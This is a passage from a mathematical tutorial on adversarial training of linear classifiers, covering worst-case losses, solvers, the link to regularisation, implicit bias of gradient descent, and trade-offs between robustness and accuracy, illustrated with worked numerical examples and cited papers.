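minimise over w, b: (1/n) Σᵢ log( 1 + exp( −yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + ε‖w‖_* ) ).

This minimisation can't be written as a linear program, but gradient descent works. The three-feature classifier from before, with w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −0.5, gives the positive example x = (1, 0.5, 1) a score of 1.5. The ℓ1 norm of w is 3.5, so an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.2 lowers the margin by 0.7, to 0.8. This raises the logistic loss from 0.201 to 0.371.

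To improve the weights, the developer needs the gradient of the worst-case loss. The logistic loss has slope −1/(1 + eᵐ) at margin m, which is −0.310 at 0.8. The worst-case margin changes with each weight wⱼ at the rate yxⱼ − ε sign(wⱼ), which gives 1 − 0.2, 0.5 + 0.2 and 1 − 0.2 for the three features. The gradient with respect to w is therefore

−0.310 × (0.8, 0.7, 0.8) = (−0.248, −0.217, −0.248).

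The attacker's best change to this input is (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2), which moves it to (0.8, 0.7, 0.8). So the gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient of the logistic loss, computed with (0.8, 0.7, 0.8) as the training input.

A gradient step of size 1 moves the weights to about (2.25, −0.78, 0.75) and the offset to −0.19. The original input's score rises to 2.41 and its worst-case margin to 1.66, while its worst-case loss falls to 0.174. This step raises the second weight by 0.22, whereas a gradient step at the unaltered input would have raised it by only 0.09.

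### Danskin's theorem

The attacker's worst change δ can move when the weights change, but by Danskin's theorem this movement does not affect the gradient. One can differentiate a maximum by finding the point where it occurs, holding that point fixed, and differentiating as usual.

Let F(w) be a linear classifier's worst-case loss on one example x, as a function of the weights w, and let δ* be the change to x that maximises the loss at the current weights. If δ* stays fixed while the weights vary, the loss at x + δ* never exceeds F, because F is the maximum over all allowed changes. The two are equal at the current weights, so the graph of the loss at x + δ* touches the graph of F from below. If both are smooth at that point, they must have the same slope there, because otherwise their graphs would cross.

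Under an ℓ∞ attack, F has a kink wherever a weight is exactly zero, because moving that feature up or down then leaves the loss unchanged. Either move gives a valid subgradient, which descent methods can use in place of the gradient at a kink.

A developer can therefore train a linear model in two equivalent ways. One is to put ε‖w‖_* into the loss and differentiate the loss that results. The other is to attack each training example, compute the ordinary gradient at the attacked point, take a gradient step, and attack again with the new weights.

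The second method carries over to neural networks. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) studies the robustness of deep networks as a robust optimisation problem with the same min-max form as above. But Danskin's theorem requires the exact maximum, and a gradient search may not find it for a network. According to *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of an online tutorial by Zico Kolter and Aleksander Mądry, training works better in practice the closer the attack comes to the true maximum, so the usual attack is projected gradient descent with many steps.

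### Why the steps have to be small

The attack-and-retrain method can fail if the developer fully retrains the model between attacks. Suppose a classifier has a single feature, equal to 0.1 for positive examples and −0.1 for negative ones, and the attacker's budget is 0.2. If the weight starts out positive, the attacker moves the positive examples to −0.1 and the negative ones to 0.1. Retraining on these examples makes the weight negative. The attacker then moves the positive examples from their original value to 0.3 and the negative ones to −0.3, and retraining makes the weight positive again. This cycle can repeat for ever, much like the one between the spam filters and spammers simulated by Dalvi and colleagues.

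The best weight in the min-max problem is zero, because the attacker can always reverse a feature this weak. Minimising the formula gives this weight directly. Gradient descent on attacked examples also reaches it, provided the steps shrink so that the weight stops jumping from one side of zero to the other.

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training* makes this distinction and calls the procedure that uses the formula "Optimal Adversarial Training". It also proves that in any Nash equilibrium of its version of the game, the classifier gives zero weight to features that aren't robust.

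### Telling 0s from 1s

Kolter and Mądry tested the method on MNIST in their tutorial's chapter on linear models, with only the digits 0 and 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. Zhang (2020) reran the experiment in *Adversarial Robustness*. The standard model is a logistic regression on the 784 pixels. For robust training, Zhang changed one line of the program to subtract 0.2 times the ℓ1 norm of the weights from every margin before computing the loss.

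| Training | Mistakes on unaltered test images | Mistakes under attack |
|---|---|---|
| standard | 2 | about 1,872 |
| robust | 9 | about 45 |

Zhang reports error rates under attack of 18.7% before robust training and 0.45% after it, but these are probably too low. The same slides give 2 mistakes as a rate of 0.0002, which implies a total of 10,000 images, the size of the MNIST test set. Only 2,115 of those images show a 0 or a 1. Dividing by 2,115 instead gives the standard model an error of about 0.1% on unaltered images and 89% under attack, and the robust model 0.4% and 2%. An incorrect total would also explain why Zhang couldn't reproduce the sharper drop in performance that the original tutorial reports.

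The attacked images looked noticeably different from the originals, but Zhang didn't think they would fool a person. The attacker's best change looked only vaguely like a digit against the standard model, but more like a zero after robust training.

The attack is exact, so no other attack with the same budget can do more damage to these two models. The tutorial's later experiment on a convolutional network has no such guarantee. Adversarial training reduced that network's error under attack from 71% to 2.8% on all ten digits, with a budget of 0.1. The 2.8% came from a 20-step search, so it is only a lower limit on the adversarial error. *From adversarial examples to training robust models* tests the network again with other attacks, including a longer search that gave an error of 2.86%, and still advises trying more attacks.

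The rise from 2 to 9 mistakes on unaltered images is weak evidence that robustness lowers accuracy, because it is small and comes from a single run in which the robust model also trained for longer and with smaller steps than the standard one. In the convolutional network, the error on unaltered images fell from 1.06% to 0.85%, which the tutorial attributes to a peculiarity of MNIST.

### Faster solvers

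Plain gradient descent on the formula is slow for a large data set because the term ε‖w‖_* has kinks, where the slope jumps instead of shrinking as the weights approach the minimum. General-purpose convex software gives accurate answers but scales poorly to many features. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) presents solvers designed for this problem.

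For classification, they move the kinks out of the loss. Apart from a scaling constant, their version of the problem is

minimise over w, t: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − t ) subject to t ≥ ε‖w‖_*.

Raising t never lowers the loss, so at the solution t can equal ε‖w‖_* and the new problem has the same answer as the old one. The objective is now smooth whenever ℓ is, as with the logistic loss. The kinks are now in the constraint, and after each gradient step the solver moves w and t to the nearest point that satisfies it.

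This correction takes little computation. Suppose that ε is 0.2 for an ℓ∞ attack and a step ends at w = (2, −1, 0.5) and t = 0.5. The constraint requires t to be at least 0.7. To reach the nearest allowed point, the solver moves every weight closer to zero by the same amount, about 0.036, and raises t to about 0.68. Any weight smaller than that amount in absolute value would become zero. The solver finds the amount by sorting the weights, which takes time of order d log d. For an ℓ2 attack, there is a direct formula.

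Gradient descent is guaranteed to converge faster when the problem is smooth. After k steps, the error is at most proportional to 1/√k on the kinked problem and 1/k on the smooth version. Accelerated gradient descent, which carries over some momentum from the previous step, improves the rate on the smooth version to 1/k². Ignoring constants, reaching an error of one thousandth takes about a million steps at the first rate, a thousand at the second and 32 at the third. On MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, the new methods also converged faster in practice than training on attacked examples.

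A full gradient step uses every training example, so it is slow when there are many. For large data sets, Ribeiro and colleagues recommend SAGA, which uses one example at a time and stores the last gradient computed for each, so that the randomness in its steps shrinks toward zero. For smaller data sets, they recommend the accelerated version of the full-gradient method.

The timings against general-purpose software are for regression, where the model predicts a number and the loss is the squared error. An attacker can increase the loss by pushing the prediction either up or down, so the worst-case loss is (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖_*)². The solver for this problem repeatedly fits a ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on squared weights, and adjusts the importance of each example and each weight after every fit. The table gives running times in seconds for this solver and for CVXPY,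 a widely used package for convex problems, run with its default solver and with MOSEK, a commercial one.

| Number of weights | CVXPY, default | CVXPY with MOSEK | Ribeiro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 141.0 | 31.6 | 12.9 |
| 30,000 | 164.6 | 100.3 | 41.9 |

The largest test problem was to predict a trait of 504 lines of wheat from 55,067 genetic markers. The new solver finished in under five minutes, while CVXPY had not converged after a day. CVXPY scales with the larger dimension, here the number of markers, whereas the new solver can take advantage of the smaller one, the number of wheat lines.

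For classification, the paper offers guarantees and convergence plots but no such speed comparison with CVXPY, so we can't infer from the wheat result how much time a spam filter's developer would save. The software requires the data to fit in memory and doesn't use graphics processors. SAGA's running time also grows quickly because the program performs the correction once per example in slow code.

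### Three or more classes

These solvers handle two classes, and Ribeiro and colleagues leave the multi-class version of logistic regression to future work. Its loss, cross-entropy, has no formula like ℓ(m − ε‖w‖_*). If c is the true class, the loss after a change δ is

log( 1 + Σ over k ≠ c of exp( gₖ + (wₖ − w_c)·δ ) ),

where gₖ is the score of rival class k minus the score of c on the unaltered input. With two classes there is one rival, and the attacker simply raises that rival's score as far as possible relative to the true class. With more classes the loss adds up contributions from several rivals, and the change that helps one may hurt another.

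For example, suppose there are two features, an ℓ∞ budget of 1, and two rival classes, A and B, that both score 2 points below the true class. The weight difference wₖ − w_c is (1, −0.2) for A and (−0.2, 1) for B.

| Change | A's score minus the true class's | B's score minus the true class's | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −2 | −2 | 0.24 |
| (1, −1), the best for A | −0.8 | −3.2 | 0.40 |
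| (−1, 1), the best for B | −3.2 | −0.8 | 0.40 |
| (1, 1) | −1.2 | −1.2 | 0.47 |

The most damaging change is (1, 1), which is not the best choice for either rival. Projected gradient descent can miss it. If it starts at (1, −1), it stays there, because the loss rises only in directions that lead out of the ball.

Cross-entropy is convex in δ, so if the ball has corners, the loss is highest at one of them. A computer can try all 2d corners of an ℓ1 ball, but an ℓ∞ ball has 2ᵈ, which is too many to try when d is large.

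The training problem is still convex in the weights, by the same proof as before, but there is no quick way to calculate the worst-case loss. One option is to assume that the attacker can use a different change against each rival class at the same time. This replaces each exponent by gₖ + ε‖wₖ − w_c‖_* and gives an upper limit on the true worst-case loss. In the example, the limit is 0.64 and the true value is 0.47. A developer can minimise this limit, but it overestimates what a real attacker can do. Another option, which Ribeiro and colleagues mention, is to train several two-class models, such as one for each class against all the others.

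A third option is to change the loss. One multi-class version of the hinge loss counts only the strongest rival: max(0, 1 + the largest gₖ). The attacker then wants to make a single rival as strong as possible, so the developer can work out the worst case for each rival separately and take the largest. The worst-case loss is exactly

max( 0, 1 + max over k ≠ c of [ gₖ + ε‖wₖ − w_c‖_* ] ),

and minimising its average is again a linear program for ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks and a second-order cone program for ℓ2.

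## Is adversarial training of a linear model the same as regularisation?

Regularising a model means changing its training problem to favour some solutions over others, usually by adding a penalty on the size of the weights, in order to prevent overfitting. Adversarial training of a linear model also brings a norm of the weights into the training problem, through the term ε‖w‖_*, and on some data it produces exactly the same classifier as a penalty would. But a developer fixes the strength of a penalty in advance, whereas the effect of ε‖w‖_* weakens as the model fits the data better.

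### Inside and outside the loss

If mᵢ is the margin of training example i, the two objectives are

penalty outside the loss: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(mᵢ) + λ‖w‖_*

adversarial training: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(mᵢ − ε‖w‖_*)

With the hinge loss, the adversarial objective is zero once every margin reaches 1 + ε‖w‖_*, however large the weights are. The regularised objective still includes λ‖w‖_*, because that penalty is added outside the loss.

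Suppose a classifier has a single weight w and no offset, and its training set is a positive example at 1 and a negative one at −1. Both examples have margin w. With the hinge loss and ε = λ = 0.5, the objectives are:

| w | Penalty outside | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |

The adversarial and penalised objectives are equal up to w = 1, because both examples are on the sloping part of the hinge loss with or without the attack. Beyond w = 1 the ordinary hinge loss is zero, so the penalty makes the penalised objective rise with w. The adversarial objective keeps falling until w = 2 and then stays at zero.

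Every positive w makes the same predictions here, but with more features the difference can change the classifier. Suppose that one training example lies close to the other class, and that classifying it correctly takes large weights. With a penalty outside the loss, smaller weights that misclassify the example can give a lower objective. If the data are robustly separable, adversarial training with the hinge loss never misclassifies the example to keep the weights small, because some choice of weights brings its objective to zero.

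The inside term acts like a penalty whose strength varies. If a share s of the examples have margins below 1 after the attack, then raising ‖w‖_* slightly while holding the unattacked margins fixed increases the objective at a rate of εs. The strength is therefore ε when all the examples have margins below 1 after the attack, and zero when none do.

### A penalty as a shared budget

An outside penalty is also an exact defence, but against a different attacker. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, gave the attacker one budget c for the whole training set, to divide among the examples in any way: ‖δ₁‖ + … + ‖δₙ‖ ≤ c. They proved that if no hyperplane classifies all the training examples correctly, then for every w and b

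max over shared attacks of Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + δᵢ) + b)) = Σᵢ max(0, 1 − mᵢ) + c‖w‖_*.

A regularised support vector machine minimises the right-hand side, so it is also the best linear classifier against this attacker. (Textbooks usually penalise the square of the norm, which leads to the same classifiers at different values of c.)

The proof has two halves:

1. The attacker can't add more than c‖w‖_*. A change δᵢ lowers the margin of example i by at most ‖δᵢ‖ ‖w‖_*, and the hinge loss never rises by more than the margin falls. Adding up over the examples gives at most c‖w‖_*.
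2. The attacker can add that much. Whatever w and b are, at least one example is on the wrong side of the hyperplane, because the data are not separable. The hinge loss of that example rises by exactly as much as its margin falls, so the attacker spends the whole budget on it.

The second half fails on separable data. If all the margins are above 1, the attacker has to use part of the budget to lower an example's margin to 1 before its loss starts to rise, so c‖w‖_* is only an upper bound on the damage. The proof also shows that an attacker who may alter only one example, by up to c, does as much damage as one who can divide the budget among several.

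### One budget for each example

In adversarial training, the attacker has a separate budget for each example. In the toy spam filter, for example, the ten emails have margins −2, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11 and 14, and an ℓ1 attacker lowers an email's margin by 4 for each unit of budget spent on that email.

| Attacker's budget | Total hinge loss |
|---|---|
| none | 3 |
| 1 unit to share among all ten emails | 7 |
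| 1 unit for each email | 14 |
| 10 units to share among all ten emails | 43 |

With a shared budget, the attacker uses all of it on the misclassified email, and the loss rises by exactly 4 per unit. With separate budgets, six of the ten units don't raise the loss, because the emails they are used on still have margins of at least 1 after the attack. The other four units raise the loss by 11 in total. No fixed multiple of ‖w‖_* matches the increase under separate budgets for every choice of weights, because the number of units that have no effect depends on the margins.

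Xu and colleagues considered separate budgets too cautious because they had in mind mainly disturbances in the data, such as measurement noise, which are unlikely to push every example in its worst direction at once. Covering every way of sharing a total budget c among n examples would require giving each example a budget of c, or nc altogether. They cite earlier experiments in which an ordinary regularised classifier often did better under neutral noise than one trained with separate budgets. Their theorem also suggests choosing the norm and strength of the penalty to match an estimate of how the data vary, which can be made, for instance, by treating half of the training set as a disturbed copy of the other half. For evasion, though, separate budgets are the realistic choice, because a spammer who rewords one message can still reword the next.

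Different objectives can still lead to the same classifier. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, proved this for the exponential loss, e^(−m), when the budget is too large for the data to be robustly separable. The attack multiplies the loss of every example by the same factor, e^(ε‖w‖_*). Taking logarithms, adversarial training therefore minimises

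log( (1/n) Σᵢ e^(−mᵢ) ) + ε‖w‖_*,

which has the norm outside. The solution also minimises the ordinary exponential loss plus λ‖w‖_*, where λ is ε times the average loss on the unaltered examples at that solution.

Adversarial training with the hinge loss similarly gives a regularised support vector machine, up to rescaling. Dividing w and b by 1 + ε‖w‖_* gives a rescaled classifier (w′, b′) that makes the same predictions. The adversarial hinge loss of the original classifier equals H/(1 − ε‖w′‖_*), where H is the ordinary hinge loss of the rescaled one. If R is the smallest possible adversarial hinge loss, then H + εR‖w′‖_* is always at least R, and it equals R when the original classifier is the adversarially trained one. The rescaled classifier therefore minimises the support vector machine objective with penalty strength εR. A developer could find it by trying every strength, but wouldn't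 know which to pick without first solving the adversarial problem.

With the logistic loss, adversarial training is not equivalent to adding a penalty outside the loss, because the attack changes how much the examples count relative to one another. An example's influence on the weights is proportional to the slope of its loss. At margins of 0 and 4 the slopes are 0.5 and 0.018, a ratio of 28 to 1. If an attack lowers both margins by 4, the slopes become 0.98 and 0.5, a ratio of about 2 to 1. Adversarial training thus spreads influence over more of the data, which an outside penalty does not do.

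For this loss, Suggala and colleagues proved bounds in place of an equivalence. If a linear classifier has logistic risk R and standard error e on unaltered inputs, then

R + ½eε‖w‖_* ≤ adversarial logistic risk ≤ R + ε‖w‖_*.

The upper bound holds because the logistic loss never rises by more than the margin falls. The lower bound holds because the loss rises at least half as fast as the margin falls on every input the classifier already gets wrong, and the share of such inputs is the standard error e. If e is 10%, the inside term acts like a penalty with a strength between 5% and 100% of ε. If the classifier makes no mistakes, the lower bound is zero. The adversarial risk comes close to the upper bound only when the attack pushes most inputs far onto the wrong side of the decision boundary.

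### Lasso, ridge and the perfect fit

The likeness is easiest to see in regression, where the worst-case loss is (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖_*)². If rᵢ = yᵢ − w·xᵢ is the error on example i, multiplying out the square and averaging gives

(1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ² + 2ε‖w‖_* · (1/n) Σᵢ |rᵢ| + ε²‖w‖_*².

The middle term is a norm penalty whose strength is proportional to the average absolute error. Two standard methods, the lasso and ridge regression, use a fixed strength λ instead. The lasso adds λ‖w‖₁ to the average squared error, and ridge regression adds λ‖w‖₂².

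*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) shows that the methods agree when all the targets yᵢ are positive, every feature averages zero, and the weights are small enough that no prediction can exceed its target. Every error is then positive or zero, so the average absolute error is just the average error. Because the features average zero, this equals the average target whatever the weights are, which makes the variable strength constant. Training against an ℓ∞ attacker then gives the lasso solution for some λ, and training against an ℓ2 attacker gives the ridge solution, although there is no formula for converting ε into λ. If the features are distributed symmetrically around zero, the methods match approximately even without the other conditions.

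Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, had already seen the resemblance when predicting disease progression in 442 diabetes patients from ten measurements such as age and blood pressure. Training against an ℓ∞ attacker set some weights to exactly zero, as the lasso does, and the weights changed with the attack budget much as lasso weights change with the penalty. Training against an ℓ2 attacker resembled ridge regression up to a budget of about 0.3, where all ten weights collapsed to zero, whereas ridge regression only shrinks weights gradually. The later paper gives the exact point of collapse: all-zero weights are optimal when the budget ε is at least ‖Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ‖ / Σᵢ|yᵢ|, with the numerator measured in the attack norm.

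It can be an advantage that the penalty's strength varies. To choose λ for the lasso with the usual guarantees, a statistician needs to know how noisy the targets are, because noisier data need a stronger penalty. In adversarial training, noisier targets produce larger errors, which automatically strengthen the penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues proved an error bound of the same order as the lasso's for an ε that doesn't depend on the noise level.

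The square-root lasso, which adds its penalty to the square root of the average squared error, is also the best defence against a particular attacker, who may change each *feature* by a limited total amount across the whole data set. As with support vector machines, the penalty is outside the loss when the examples have a shared limit on the changes.

The methods differ most when the model has more weights than there are examples and can fit the data perfectly. Take the simplest perfect fit, with one example, x = 1 and y = 1, and one weight. Ridge regression minimises (1 − w)² + λw², the lasso (1 − w)² + λ|w|, and adversarial training (|1 − w| + ε|w|)². The table shows the best weight for each:

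| λ or ε | Ridge | Lasso | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0 |

Ridge regression and the lasso fit the example perfectly only in the limit as λ goes to zero, whereas adversarial training does so for every budget ε up to 1 and sets the weight to zero above that. The squared error is almost flat near a perfect fit, so slightly shrinking the weight reduces the penalty while barely increasing the error. The worst-case loss has a kink there. Shrinking the weight by a small amount r adds r to the error and reduces the penalty by only εr, so the loss rises when ε is below 1.

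With more weights than examples, there are usually infinitely many perfect fits. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that adversarial training with a budget up to a certain threshold returns the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm, called the minimum-norm interpolator. The threshold is 1/(n · maxᵢ|αᵢ|), where the numbers α₁, …, αₙ maximise Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ while keeping the attack norm of Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ at or below 1. In the one-example case, α and the threshold are both 1. The result requires that no example's features be a linear combination of the others'. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, the training error dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted budget.

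Below the threshold, changing the budget has no effect on the model, and the model fits all of its training data, including the noise, which can make its predictions worse. When Ribeiro and colleagues predicted a trait of wheat from 1,000 genetic markers, the lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training, each with its best setting, did clearly better than the minimum-ℓ1-norm interpolator. With more markers, the three performed about equally well.

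If the interpolator's weights have a small norm, attacks bounded in the dual norm can do only limited damage. But a minimum-ℓ2-norm interpolator can become more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks as features are added, because the bound on the damage from those attacks grows with the square root of the number of features. Training with the perturbation size expected at test time was not always best.

### Which classifier does gradient descent choose?

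Separable data are the classification counterpart of a perfect fit. No finite weights minimise the logistic or exponential loss on such data, because doubling weights that separate the data doubles every margin and lowers the loss. Gradient descent therefore makes the weights grow without bound, and only their direction, w/‖w‖₂, converges. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, in ordinary training without an offset, it converges to the direction with the largest Euclidean margin. A support vector machine finds the same direction, although the objective here contains no penalty. Researchers call this preference the algorithm's implicit bias.

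Li and colleagues proved the adversarial version. If the data are robustly separable, gradient descent on the adversarial loss converges to the direction that solves

maximise over ‖w‖₂ = 1: minᵢ mᵢ − ε‖w‖_*.

This is the support vector machine for a data set that contains the whole ball around each example instead of the example alone. The problem now involves two norms, the Euclidean norm from gradient descent and the dual norm from the attacker.

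Against an ℓ2 attacker the two norms are the same. Every candidate has ‖w‖₂ = 1 and loses the same margin ε, so adversarial training converges to the same direction as ordinary training, but it can do so much faster. After T steps its error in direction is of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/log T for ordinary training. Ignoring constants and those factors, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 100 steps instead of 22,000. The faster rate requires the developer to choose the attack budget ε to suit the planned number of steps. Ordinary training slows down because its gradients shrink as the margins grow. The attack multiplies the gradients of the exponential loss by e^(ε‖w‖₂), so they shrink more slowly.

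An ℓ∞ attacker does change the direction of the weight vector. Among weight vectors of Euclidean length 1, the ℓ1 norm ranges from 1, when all the weight is on one feature, to √d, when it is spread evenly. Subtracting ε‖w‖₁ from the margin therefore favours classifiers that rely on few features. To prove convergence under this attack, Li and colleagues had to assume step sizes that shrink exponentially with the square root of the dimension, far smaller than those used in practice. Feng and Paudice removed that assumption, proving convergence to the same direction for any constant step size. Their error bound after t steps is of order ln ln t/ln t, compared with 1/√(ln t) in the earlier result.

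### Two points and a square

Feng and Paudice showed that their rate is tight using a data set of two points, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labelled positive. The classifier has no offset. The attack is ℓ∞ with a budget of 1/4, so each point can move anywhere in a square of side 1/2 centred on its original position.

In ordinary training, the first point alone determines the direction with the largest margin. This direction points at the first point, so it is (1/2, 1/4) divided by its length, or (0.894, 0.447). The second point has a margin of 0.671 in this direction, more than the first point's 0.559, so it does not affect the direction.

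The attacker can move the first point to (1/4, 0), erasing its second feature, and the second point to (1/4, 1/4). If both weights are positive or zero, the worst-case margins are w₁/4 and (w₁ + w₂)/4. The smaller margin is w₁/4, so the best direction is (1, 0).

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting direction | (0.894, 0.447) | (1, 0) |
| Smallest margin before the attack | 0.559 | 0.500 |
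| Smallest margin after the attack | 0.224 | 0.250 |
| Smallest ℓ∞ change that causes an error | 0.417 | 0.500 |

No change of 1/4 makes either classifier misclassify a point. The adversarially trained classifier can also tolerate larger changes, but it has a smaller Euclidean margin on the original points.

Gradient descent approaches (1, 0) very slowly. The attack has no effect when the weights are zero, so the first step, of size η, leads to (0.5η, 0.375η). Each later step adds positive multiples of (1/4, 0) and (1/4, 1/4), so the second weight never stops growing. But the second point has the larger worst-case margin, so its share of each step shrinks. In the long run the first weight grows like 4 ln t and the second like 4 ln ln t. Based on these leading terms, the ratio of the second weight to the first is about 0.19 after a million steps and still about 0.12 after a trillion. Stopping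 after any realistic number of steps therefore gives a classifier between the two limits in the table.

### A loss that keeps rising

On any fixed, robustly separable data set, the adversarial logistic loss goes to zero roughly in proportion to 1/t after t steps, but it may not fall at every step. In ordinary logistic regression, large steps can make the loss rise and fall at first, but after some point it falls at every step, and a well-chosen large step size can reduce it to about 1/T² after T steps. Feng and Paudice proved that adversarial training has no such guarantee by constructing a data set on which the loss increases at infinitely many steps, whatever the step size.

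The data set is a single positive example with one strong feature, equal to 2, and a huge number of weak ones, each smaller than the attacker's budget ε. The best weight for each weak feature is zero, as in the previous section, but gradient descent with a constant step size keeps moving the weight back and forth across zero. Each of these weights stays small, but together they add a lot to ‖w‖₁, and the attacker lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁. This can reduce the margin by more than the strong feature increases it.

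For any planned number of steps T that is large enough for the budget, Feng and Paudice can choose the number of faint features so that the loss after T steps is still above a constant that depends only on the budget. No step size avoids this. Their construction uses 16T⁴ faint features, or 1.6 billion for 100 steps. It rules out a guarantee that covers every data set, but gives little indication of how often the loss would stay this high on a data set of ordinary size.

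## Does robustness cost accuracy?

In the test on handwritten 0s and 1s, the adversarially trained model made slightly more mistakes on unaltered images, but one comparison isn't enough to tell whether robustness was the cause. To find out whether robustness itself reduces accuracy, theorists assume that the developer has unlimited data and can find the best classifier exactly. If the classifier with the lowest adversarial error still makes more mistakes on unaltered inputs than another classifier would, more data or training won't recover the lost accuracy.

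### Two Gaussian classes

Suppose that two classes are equally common. Positive inputs scatter around a point μ and negative inputs around −μ, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every feature. The classes mirror each other, so we can leave out the offset. The margin y(w·x) then has a normal distribution with mean w·μ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. The attacker lowers every margin by ε‖w‖_*, so

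adversarial error = Φ( (ε‖w‖_* − w·μ) / (σ‖w‖₂) ),

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. With ε = 0 this is the standard error, which is lowest when w points in the direction of μ.

Under an ℓ2 attack the dual norm is ‖w‖₂, which cancels:

adversarial error = Φ( ε/σ − w·μ/(σ‖w‖₂) ).

The attack adds ε/σ whatever the weights are, so μ is still the best direction at every budget. The attacker causes more errors, but the developer has no reason to change the classifier, so robustness does not reduce accuracy.

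Under an ℓ∞ attack the dual norm is ‖w‖₁. If each weight has the same sign as the matching entry of μ, then

w·μ − ε‖w‖₁ = Σⱼ |wⱼ| (|μⱼ| − ε).

A feature with |μⱼ| below ε makes a negative contribution, so its best weight is zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best weights for the other features are proportional to |μⱼ| − ε. The best classifier therefore uses μ with every entry shrunk towards zero by ε:

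wⱼ = sign(μⱼ) · max(|μⱼ| − ε, 0).

Its adversarial error is Φ(−‖w‖₂/σ).

### One strong feature and 300 weak ones

Let σ = 1, and suppose μ has one entry of 1 and 300 entries of 0.1. The Euclidean length of μ is √(1 + 3) = 2, so the ordinary optimum, w = μ, has a standard error of Φ(−2), or 2.3%. The strong feature alone would give an error of Φ(−1), or 15.9%. Together, the weak features account for most of the accuracy, although each is nearly useless alone.

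An ℓ∞ attacker who changes every feature by 0.2 lowers the average margin by 0.2 × 31 = 6.2, from 4 to −2.2, because the ℓ1 norm of μ is 31. The margin has a standard deviation of 2, so the adversarial error is Φ(1.1), or 86.4%. The robust optimum ignores all 300 weak features, because their mean of 0.1 is smaller than the attacker's change of 0.2. Its adversarial error is Φ(−0.8), or 21.2%, but its standard error is 15.9%.

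The same formulas give the errors at other budgets:

| Budget ε | Ordinary optimum, under attack | Robust optimum, under attack | Robust optimum, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.05 | 11.0% | 9.9% | 2.8% |
| 0.1 | 32.6% | 18.4% | 15.9% |
| 0.2 | 86.4% | 21.2% | 15.9% |

The loss of standard accuracy is small up to a budget of 0.05, rises steeply until the best classifier stops using the weak features at 0.1, and then stays the same. For comparison, an ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 1 would raise the adversarial error to 15.9%, but the best classifier's standard error would still be 2.3%.

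### Would a more flexible classifier help?

The robust optimum above is the best linear classifier. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) proved in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* that no other classifier, including a neural network, can do better for these classes.

Their proof uses a simple attacker who moves every positive input by −z and every negative input by +z, for some fixed z in the perturbation ball. The altered inputs again form two Gaussian classes, now centred at μ − z and −(μ − z). No classifier of any kind can separate these classes with an error below Φ(−‖μ − z‖₂/σ). The attacker picks the z that brings the two centres closest together. For an ℓ∞ attack, this z cancels up to ε of each entry of μ and leaves the shrunken μ from before, so the lower bound equals the linear classifier's error.

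In the example, this attacker erases the weak features and leaves 0.8 of the strong one. The lowest adversarial error any classifier can reach is therefore 21.2%. A classifier with the lowest possible standard error must agree with the ordinary optimum almost everywhere, so its adversarial error is 86.4%.

The theorem covers correlated features and any closed, convex, symmetric set of changes. Bhagoji and colleagues trace the conflict to a mismatch between two measures of distance. When the noise is equally strong in every direction, Euclidean distance determines how well a classifier can separate the classes. An ℓ2 attacker's budget limits the same distance, so one classifier is best at every budget. An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each feature separately, so the attacker can change hundreds of weak features at once.

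### Features with different variances

An ℓ2 attack can also create a conflict between robustness and accuracy if the noise is stronger in some directions than in others. If the noise has covariance Σ, the best weights without an attack are Σ⁻¹μ, which favour low-variance features. The best weights against an ℓ2 attacker are (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ grows with the attack budget. Adding τ to every variance reduces the advantage of low-variance features.

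For example, take μ = (1, 0.2), with standard deviations of 1 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second. The second feature is reliable, but a small change can reverse it. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.2, τ is about 0.094, and the two optima are:

| | Ratio of second weight to first | Standard error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum | 20 | 1.3% | 32.8% |
| Robust optimum | 2.1 | 8.2% | 17.5% |

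*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) uses this rule to analyse transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer can learn a new task from labelled examples in its input, without retraining. Kumano asks whether a transformer that has been adversarially trained once, on many tasks, can then make robust predictions on new tasks from unaltered examples alone. In Kumano's setup, all the tasks share the same μ and Σ, but each rotates the feature space at random. The transformers are "linear", meaning they use a simplified form of attention, the operation that combines information from different parts of the input.

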